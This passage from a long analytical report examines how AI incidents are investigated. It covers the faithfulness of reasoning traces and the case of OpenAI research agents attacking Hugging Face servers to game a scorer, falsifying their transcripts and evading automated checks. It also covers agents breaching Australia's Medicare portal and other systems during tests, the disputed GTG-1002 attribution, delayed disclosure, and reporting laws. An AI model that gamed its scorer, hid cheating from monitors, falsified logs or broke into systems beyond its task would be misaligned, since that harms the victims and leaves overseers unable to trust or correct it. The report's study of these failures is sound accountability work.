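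A model's written reasoning can still omit the causes of its actions. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, a rival developer, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning referred to the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent.

When a trace doesn't mention an action or motive, that is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The investigators found that agents very rarely wrote about hiding their actions from people, though they often wrote about evading automated checks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint report, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent could have had such a motive without writing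 about it.

Traces are more informative when a task is long and difficult. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything, but it can hardly plan an attack lasting several days that way. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning, models needed considerable help to hide their intentions from a monitor. The traces also contain many plans that the agents later carried out, which is a good reason to take the traces seriously.

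Training can make reasoning traces less reliable as evidence. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a monitor given a model's traces caught 95 percent of its cheating on coding tasks, while a monitor given only the model's actions caught 60 percent. But after they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI says it tries to avoid training on reasoning traces. If it avoided doing so with the research model, that model's traces are more trustworthy, but the investigators could not examine the training.

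The agents seem not to have expected anyone to use their reasoning as evidence against them. They worked hard to falsify records of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, and one suggested that its thoughts might not be logged. People have less reason to lie when they think nobody is listening, and the same seems true of the agents in their reasoning.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the monitoring system OpenAI now uses on reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and OpenAI tested the system on an attack it already knew about. Even if confirmed, the result would show only that traces reveal what agents are doing, which is easier to show than why they are doing it.

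The traces are strong evidence that many agents had worked out that the attack was outside their task, since they wrote this down and went ahead anyway. They are fairly good evidence of the agents' short-term plans, but much weaker evidence of why the model had become so persistent. OpenAI reports that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training rewarded them. It says only that this "may have contributed" to the attack.

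An experiment could test the motive more directly. Researchers could run the same model on the same impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment and tell half the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If the investigators are right, those agents should submit their flags and stop. But the investigators did not have access to the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution and it preserves the evidence, though it also means nobody can run the experiment for now.

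### Where the reports differ

OpenAI's report and the joint report both rely on OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own report, so they are not independent sources. The security firm CrowdStrike also checked key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so differences between the two reports are still informative.

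| Point | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Looking up solutions was "a primary driver" | Mainly understanding the scorer |
| Share of GPT-5.6 Sol | A secondary role | About 5 percent |
| Working credentials found on 10 July | 14 | Two |
| Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | 17:24, from an agent's trace | About 16:00 |
| Period described | May to late July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |

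OpenAI and the investigators disagree less about motive than they seem to. OpenAI also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer, days after they had found the correct flag. However, OpenAI lists the search for solutions first, while the investigators consider that the lesser motive. Some earlier statements have also changed. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an edit to one published account replaced strong language about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

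The times may differ because they refer to different events or because the clocks were out of sync. The investigators had to reconstruct most of their times, usually to within a minute but occasionally with errors of hours. Hugging Face's server logs could show which explanation is correct.

The two reports also give different impressions of how many tasks were impossible. The investigators cite an estimate by ExploitGym's designers that 30 to 40 percent cannot be solved in the permitted way, or about 270 to 360 of the 898. OpenAI counts only the 198 that its models had never answered correctly. Both figures can be right if models had sometimes found a flag by a forbidden route, because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so being stuck clearly contributed greatly to what followed.

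The most important difference concerns what OpenAI knew beforehand. Its technical report says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI made repairs after an outage in early July and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings.

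The joint report could not assess any of this because OpenAI's handling of the matter was outside its scope. The facts OpenAI published are probably true, because they embarrass the company, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew and when, and no outsider has checked whether the list of warnings is complete.

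## AI incidents known through the developer's disclosure

Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion itself and kept its own logs. Several other AI incidents became public mostly because a developer described them, and the developer's account is most of the evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used its records to accuse the Chinese state. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each admitted to break-ins by their own models.

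### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations. It investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it found them, and on 13 November published a blog post, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers, whom it labelled GTG-1002, had targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

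Anthropic has varied how firmly it blames China:

- **Blog post, November 2025:** It assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored.
- **Full report, November 2025:** Anthropic stated this as a fact, without a confidence level.
- **Testimony to Congress, December 2025:** Logan Graham, who leads a research team at the company, wrote "high confidence" in his prepared statement but left it out of his opening remarks. Both appear in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the record of the hearing.
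- **Later report, September 2026:** Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

The word "suspected" may not mean that Anthropic had become less confident, since it used the word for other groups in that report too. But someone who read only the full 2025 report would have thought the matter settled. Anthropic also didn't explain what it meant by "high confidence", a phrase that has no fixed probability.

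Most of Anthropic's 13-page report described what the hackers did with Claude. It named none of the targets and gave no grounds for blaming China. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers. The report also had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own systems.

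Security researchers criticized the report within days. British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a specialist who goes by djnn listed the traces that such reports normally include. Dan Tentler, who co-founded a security firm, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

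Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still did not know how often humans had to step in. This is also a question of attribution, because it concerns how much of the work the model did and how much its operators did. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but nobody outside the company could test that estimate.

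An error in Anthropic's blog post shows why outside checks are useful. The post originally said the attack made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The speed was one of Anthropic's main reasons for thinking that an AI had done most of the work. The corrected figure still supports that conclusion, since people can't type that fast, but readers had no data from which to spot the error.

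Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators privately to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements. This helps some defenders but does much less to support the accusation, because Anthropic's report names no outside body that had confirmed who the hackers were.

### The grounds for blaming China

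Klein gave CyberScoop some of the grounds for the attribution, and Graham gave Congress a similar list a month later:

| Ground | How strongly it points to the Chinese state |
|---|---|
| The network the hackers used to hide, and overlaps with earlier Chinese state groups | Potentially strongly, but Anthropic published no details |
| Targets that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence | Weakly without names, since many governments spy on ministries and technology firms |
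| Office hours, lunch breaks and free weekends on Chinese time | Weakly, since Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share the time zone |
| No activity on Chinese holidays | More strongly to people in China, but not to their employer |

The holiday evidence is hard to match with the dates. Graham said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, which puts the start in early September at the earliest. The investigation took ten more days, until about the end of the month. China had no official public holiday between early June and 1 October 2025. The hackers may have used their accounts earlier, while preparing, or kept some of them into October. Anthropic could resolve this by naming the holiday.

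Even if all the behavioural evidence is right, it mainly shows where the hackers were. A criminal gang or a private company in China could keep the same hours. The argument for state sponsorship therefore depends on the network evidence and on whatever else Anthropic held back. (Klein said he could not disclose everything.)

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could use a private one. She guessed that they wanted to be seen. She may be right, but the odd choice could equally suggest that the hackers weren't state-sponsored, and the public evidence doesn't favor either explanation.

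In 2025 Anthropic stressed how well resourced and professional the group was, but the company's later report weakens that as evidence of who was responsible. By September 2026 its investigators had concluded that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an attack, because AI lets individuals carry out attacks that once required a state's resources.

Anthropic also had an interest in the attribution. In the same testimony, Graham asked Congress to restrict adversaries' access to advanced chips, and an attack by the Chinese state is a good argument for doing that. However, the company was also disclosing that hackers had misused its product. Neither fact shows whether the attribution is correct, but an accuser with a stake in the answer has more reason to let someone else check the claim.

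At a press conference on 14 November 2025, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the details and called the accusation groundless and without evidence (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). His denial carries little weight because he did not know the details, but his complaint about the evidence was fair, given what had been published.

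Others soon repeated the charge. In a letter asking Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) described a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, citing Anthropic's report and adding no corroboration. CyberScoop's article stated that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and only a handful of successes. Without a list of victims, readers could easily miss this error.

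### How other cyber accusers handle evidence

Private companies accused governments of hacking long before Anthropic did. The best-known example is *APT1*, a February 2013 report by the American security firm Mandiant. It attributed the theft of data from at least 141 organisations to the Chinese army's Unit 61398 in Shanghai.

Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators with the report, including domain names and file fingerprints. It also described 1,905 times it had watched the hackers log in to their attack computers. In 97 percent of these, the hackers connected from Shanghai IP addresses, using machines set to simplified Chinese. Mandiant kept most victims anonymous, which shows that a company can publish technical evidence while protecting victims.

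The step from Shanghai to Unit 61398 was an inference, which Mandiant supported with the unit's location, size and mission. Mandiant said the only alternative it could see was another large, secret group of Chinese speakers doing the same work next to the unit. China's defence ministry replied that hackers often hijack other people's internet addresses. Because Mandiant had given specific evidence, the security writer Jeffrey Carr could make a specific objection, that it had not properly tested whether another country could be responsible.

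In May 2014 an American grand jury indicted five officers of the unit, and the indictment identified one of them by an online name that Mandiant had already published. The match supports Mandiant's finding, but prosecutors may have used its report as a lead, and no court has tried the officers.

Governments have agreed a loose rule on such accusations. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including China and the United States, wrote that accusations against states over wrongful cyber acts "should be substantiated". They added that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government, and the office-hours evidence has the same weakness. But the experts did not specify who must supply the evidence, how much, or whether they must publish it.

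In *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the American law professor Kristen Eichensehr argued that international law should require states to publish enough evidence with an accusation for others to cross-check or corroborate it. This test doesn't require anyone to agree first on a percentage of certainty. She also wanted many accusers, private and public, to check one another, and any new international body to add to them rather than replace them.

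The American, British and French governments have resisted such a duty. They argue mainly that hackers can learn from published evidence how investigators caught them. This risk is real, and Mandiant accepted it when it released its indicators. But Eichensehr's test doesn't require an accuser to publish everything. A few indicators may be enough if other investigators already have records to compare them with.

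Her proposal concerns states, but if the same test applied to companies, Anthropic's published case on GTG-1002 would fail it. A developer does face a difficulty that Mandiant didn't, because Mandiant investigated on victims' networks, where other firms could find the same traces, while much of Anthropic's evidence sat on its own servers. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the hackers used Claude. The victims could therefore be valuable witnesses, and one of them could publish its own findings without Anthropic revealing anything.

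Anthropic has since moved closer to normal practice. Its September 2026 report attributed another operation to a Russian group and compared this attribution with what others had published about the group. The report named the group's malware, gave one operator's online handle, included a section for indicators of compromise, and cited a July report from Microsoft on one of the techniques. A sceptic can follow up these details, but the attribution still depends partly on private logs.

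### When the developer's own model did it

When a developer reports a break-in by its own model, the main worries are what it left out and how long it waited.

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and an agency called Services Australia runs it. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, got into Medicare's statistics portal and took files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament, in Australian time:

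- **19 June:** The agent got into the portal at about 4 or 5 a.m., when it was still 18 June in the United States.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing old test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff saw the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later.
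- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that the portal had a weakness and took it offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office heard about it.
- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public.

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gives the usual figure for the delay in its headline. That figure counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. On a single clock it is 83 days. For about 54 of them, by its own account, OpenAI didn't know, and for the other 29 it knew and had not told the agency. (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, which may be the same day in American time.)

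The two other cases are less well documented. According to Braddish, in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests, after someone mistakenly gave it internet access. Anadolu reported that the tests dated back to April. In September Google confirmed intrusions from May involving its Gemini models, but only after a press report.

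| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) | Gemini intrusions (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 18 June 2026, US time | From April 2026; exact dates unknown | May 2026 |
| When the developer knew | By 12 August | Unknown, but by 30 July | Unknown, but by September |
| When the victim heard | 10 September | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who made it public | The Australian prime minister, 24 September | Anthropic, 30 July | The press, then Google in September |
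| What an outsider has verified | That the portal had a weakness; result of the agency's log check unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The victim's government announced the Medicare breach and later released its correspondence, so we know far more about that case than about the other two. This makes OpenAI look worse than its competitors, perhaps unfairly. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic or Google told their victims faster or more slowly.

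Google's confirmation is also less informative than a voluntary disclosure would have been, because a company answering a press report can confirm what the reporter already has and stop there. The confirmation is useful evidence that the intrusions happened, but it provides little evidence of whether there were more.

### Why the delay matters

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

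Waiting for more facts makes sense before accusing someone else, because a mistake can harm an innocent party, but it is a poor reason to delay a confession. If OpenAI had been wrong in August, Services Australia would have lost a few days to a false alarm. Kwon told the committee that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Australia said in November that it would make prompt reporting compulsory.

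A late warning also makes the developer's account harder to check. Services Australia's logs are the best independent record of what the agent did, and by 18 September its staff were reviewing them to see whether the activity went beyond OpenAI's description. An agency that deleted its logs after 60 days could not have made this check.

The agency could also have missed something that OpenAI chose not to publish. According to Novaknown, Albanese said the model had written files to an internal server, while OpenAI's public account mentioned only health statistics and the names of internal files. But in an email to the agency, which ABC News later obtained, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had created a small test file on the server. This largely supported Albanese's claim, though he spoke of more than one file. Both sides agreed that there was no evidence of access to patient records.

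The victim agency also wanted some control over publicity, and on 18 September its security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to secure the portal, which is reasonable. But both organisations had something to be embarrassed about, and the agreement would have let either of them keep information from the public.

### Incidents nobody has reported

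The cases in the table are known because someone chose to reveal them, so they can't show how common such incidents are. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind. By October it had confirmed access to at least five Australian government websites, up from at least four in September. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records. A company that searches more thoroughly will find more incidents, so it may look more dangerous than one that hardly searches.

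Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that his company had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. Infobae reports that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records. The value of such a statement depends on how many real cases the search would have caught.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of at least one such case was 30 percent before Anthropic searched. If the search had an 80 percent chance of finding a case that existed, an empty result lowers that probability to about 8 percent. If the search had only a 30 percent chance, the probability falls only to 23 percent. Anthropic could make its statement more convincing by planting artificial incidents in the records and publishing how many its search found.

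### Tests with public records

Governments can collect some evidence themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests AI models, had its own records of 122 test runs from July 2026, so it did not have to ask a developer what had happened in them.

The main advantage is that the institute's records include the uneventful runs. When a developer announces that its model broke into three organisations, outsiders don't know whether that was three times in a hundred runs or in a billion. Investigators can estimate a rate from a complete set of runs. If a model never did something in 122 comparable and independent runs, its true rate is probably below about 2.5 percent. If it did so in half of them, the true rate is probably between about 41 and 59 percent. Investigators can also have a second person read the same records, or repeat a run that looks odd.

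A test has limits as evidence. The institute may need the developer's help to get an unreleased model, and the version it tests may differ from the one that caused an incident. A model might also behave differently if it detects the test. Even with perfect records, a high rate of break-ins in testing would only make a developer's account of a real break-in more believable. To establish what an agent took from the Medicare portal on 19 June, investigators need the logs of OpenAI and Services Australia.

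## Whether weapons-attribution standards fit AI incidents

Investigators of weapons attacks grade their confidence, treat what happened and who did it as separate questions, test rival explanations, look for independent sources and record who handled each item of evidence. These practices are also useful for AI incidents, but the evidence is different, there are more possible culprits, and the party holding the records is usually a company within a court's jurisdiction.

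### Which practices carry over

Graded confidence standards can be applied to AI incidents with almost no change, because a standard such as "reasonable grounds to believe" describes how well evidence supports a claim, whether the evidence is soil or a server log. If Anthropic had used the IIT's definition when it blamed China for the GTG-1002 campaign, readers would have better understood what "high confidence" meant.

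Separating the act from the perpetrator matters even more with AI, because more parties can be involved in causing the harm. The developer trains the model. A deployer, often another company, may build a product on it, and a user then gives that product instructions. Someone may also have stolen the model or another person's account. More than one of these parties can be responsible for the same incident.

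Identifying the model used in an incident doesn't always narrow down who was behind it. Millions of people can use a popular commercial model, so its involvement is weak evidence, like the presence of chlorine in Syria. An unreleased model is more like sarin from a government stockpile, since normally only the developer or a thief could have run it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case because the developer has no logs of what other people do with their copies.

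Investigators of a chemical attack also ask who ordered it. An AI agent may cause an incident that nobody ordered, as seems to have happened at Hugging Face. In such cases it is often more useful to ask who knew of the danger and failed to warn others, which was the deciding question in the Corfu Channel case. Investigators can answer it from dated alerts and staff messages, without having to infer the model's objective.

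The practice of testing rival explanations also applies to AI incidents. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such behaviour, points out that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's intent. When researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations, such as the model misreading an instruction or believing that it was in a simulation. The explanation also affects who is responsible, since a misleading instruction points towards the user or deployer and a habit learned in training points towards the developer.

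AI investigators can load a preserved model, give it the same task and change one thing at a time, an advantage over chemical weapons investigators, who cannot repeat an attack. METR published a framework for investigating AI incidents in July 2026. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be allowed to run every model involved and to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first investigations to establish basic facts sooner.

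Failing to reproduce the behaviour is weaker evidence than reproducing it. Suppose a model breaks out of its task once in 1,000 runs. A deployer that runs it 10,000 times a month will see about ten such incidents a month, but 100 laboratory reruns will have about a 90% chance of showing none. Incidents involving hundreds of agents exchanging messages are also hard to recreate. Investigators need the exact version of the model, along with its tools, instructions and settings, and the developer may have since retrained or withdrawn it.

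Corroboration works the same way in AI incidents as in weapons cases, but the second source usually has to come from outside the developer. The victim's server logs are an obvious source. Cloud hosts, internet providers and deployers may have other logs or records.

Chain of custody needs new methods, because somebody can edit a log without leaving a trace. A company can make such edits detectable with a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even a comma in the file produces a different string. If the company sends an outside body the hash of each hour's logs, that body learns nothing about their contents but can later check whether anyone has changed them. If each hash also covers the one before it, nobody can remove an hour from the middle without being detected.

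A hash proves only that a record has not changed since the company sealed it. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts while they were working, and sealing those transcripts afterward would have preserved the false entries. The logging system therefore also has to be one that the agents cannot tamper with.

| | Chemical attack | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Samples, munition remains, witnesses | Logs, the model, the victim's servers |
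| Who usually controls it | Whoever holds the ground | Developer, deployer and victim |
| How it gets lost | Weather, burial, clean-up | Routine deletion, editing, retraining |
| Can investigators repeat the event? | No, though they can simulate parts of it | Often, if someone kept the model and its setup |
| International list of banned acts | The Chemical Weapons Convention | None |
| Who can compel access | In practice, nobody | Courts and some regulators |

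### Courts and regulators instead of inspectors

No treaty lists the acts that an AI system must never commit, and there is no equivalent of the OPCW for AI. National laws ban breaking into computers, but generally only when a person does it intentionally. An investigator can therefore establish that an agent broke into a server without establishing that anyone committed a crime.

A court can make a company produce evidence, which no judge could have done with the Syrian air force. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them for a copyright case. OpenAI objected that this harmed its users' privacy, but it had to comply until that September. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

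A court can act only when someone brings a case, though, and only if it has power over the company. A victim in Australia may struggle to get records from a company in California, and a developer protected by its government may be almost as hard for a court to compel as a state.

Several laws now require developers to report incidents without waiting for a lawsuit:

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
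|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the EU's code of practice | In force; regulators gained enforcement powers on 2 August |
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January |
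| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred, or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour warning if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois requirements as similar to California's, but with independent audits of companies' compliance.

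### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

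The European Commission's AI Office can also ask for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request under Article 91 of the Act must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查* reports that developers can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act thus allows fines for refusing to answer, but doesn't tell regulators to presume anything from a refusal.

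The AI Office used this power within weeks of getting it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the questions were needed because the companies' reports gave no overall picture and Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

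Whether the Act covers these incidents is also disputed, since most happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers contest its reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. This reading protects victims, but a developer can't know in advance which tests a model will escape. To be safe, it would have to keep full records of all of them, which would probably help investigators.

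### California and New York

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, that results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside tests designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

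The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover it, and that state senator Scott Wiener calls this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill. The last part of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident comes closest to the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but whether it applies depends largely on the developer's judgement of how much the risk has increased.

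California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI said in August that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past security controls (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*). This would create more of the records that investigators need, but would not by itself give outsiders access to them.

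New York's deadline has a better trigger. The 72 hours start when the facts make it reasonable to believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until its internal investigation is over. That is close to the reasonable grounds standard. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The public will also be able to report suspected incidents, which gives the state a source other than the developer.

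National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the reporting duty applies to all developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must register and publish safety frameworks. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

The California and New York reports go to state offices, not to the victim. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to New York within three days, Services Australia might still have heard nothing for a month, and other states might not have heard either. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential reports between states. A similar channel to victims would be at least as useful, since their logs are often the only check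 on the developer's account.

### Access by invitation

OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a period. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public. METR accepted worse terms for the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI could remove any non-public information.

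Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits. The exclusion of customer data is the most serious for attribution. METR may be able to read what one of Anthropic's own test agents did if it breaks into a company, but if a customer's agent does so, the transcript is customer data. An investigator trying to decide whether the user, the deployer or the developer was responsible would then lack the best evidence.

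Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic's lowest tier of access covers narrow investigations, and evaluators need approval to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

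The companies still choose their own evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, already ran a joint business group with it. (METR is also investigating the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July.)

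*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but is voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor who checks controls may be able to say whether a company's logging works, but that is different from investigating an incident, and the announced milestones don't include handing over logs after one.

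The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, a news article from that month, quotes both governments' statements, and neither defines an incident or specifies what evidence must accompany a warning. In mid-November the two governments were still developing the channel, which would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but the government receiving a warning would still have to decide whether to believe it.

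### If a developer withholds its logs

The case for drawing an adverse inference when a developer refuses to show investigators its logs is that nobody else may have the evidence. Critics quoted in SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* say that AI companies largely investigate themselves and may have a conflict of interest. If withholding logs has no consequences for a company, a guilty one will withhold them.

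Some courts can already do this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which national governments must put into law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person with a plausible claim for damage can ask a judge to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't, the court must presume the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. Only individuals can use the directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

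American federal courts can treat disputed facts as proven if a party disobeys an order to produce evidence. But when a party loses electronic records, a judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to deprive the other side of them.

Whether regulators and outside investigators should reason in the same way is more controversial. There are several objections:

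- **Trade secrets:** A person familiar with past dealings with the developers told Reuters that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to risk. An innocent company can therefore have a strong reason to refuse.
- **Security:** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some of it could help malicious actors.
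- **Privacy:** Logs of a commercial model contain other people's conversations, as the dispute over ChatGPT's logs showed.
- **False accusations:** A competitor could invent a break-in and exploit the refusal.

The first three are good reasons not to publish logs. They are much weaker reasons to refuse an expert who would read the relevant part in private, and Anthropic uses the security argument to explain why it gives evaluators access. Investigators can deal with most false accusations by asking for independent evidence first, as the human rights courts did. A hospital can meet this requirement with its own logs of a break-in.

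The remaining objection is that companies might stop reporting incidents if they expect every report to lead to a demand for more logs and every refusal to count against them. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, which probably nobody else would have found.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting an unnoticed incident costs a company $10 million in investigations and lost business, while a concealed incident has a 20 percent chance of being discovered. Concealment is then cheaper on average unless discovery would cost more than $50 million. New York's largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, so nearly all of the deterrent would have to come from damage to the company's reputation. The EU's maximum fine would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. If adverse inferences doubled the cost of reporting, discovery would have to cost more than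 $100 million to deter concealment.

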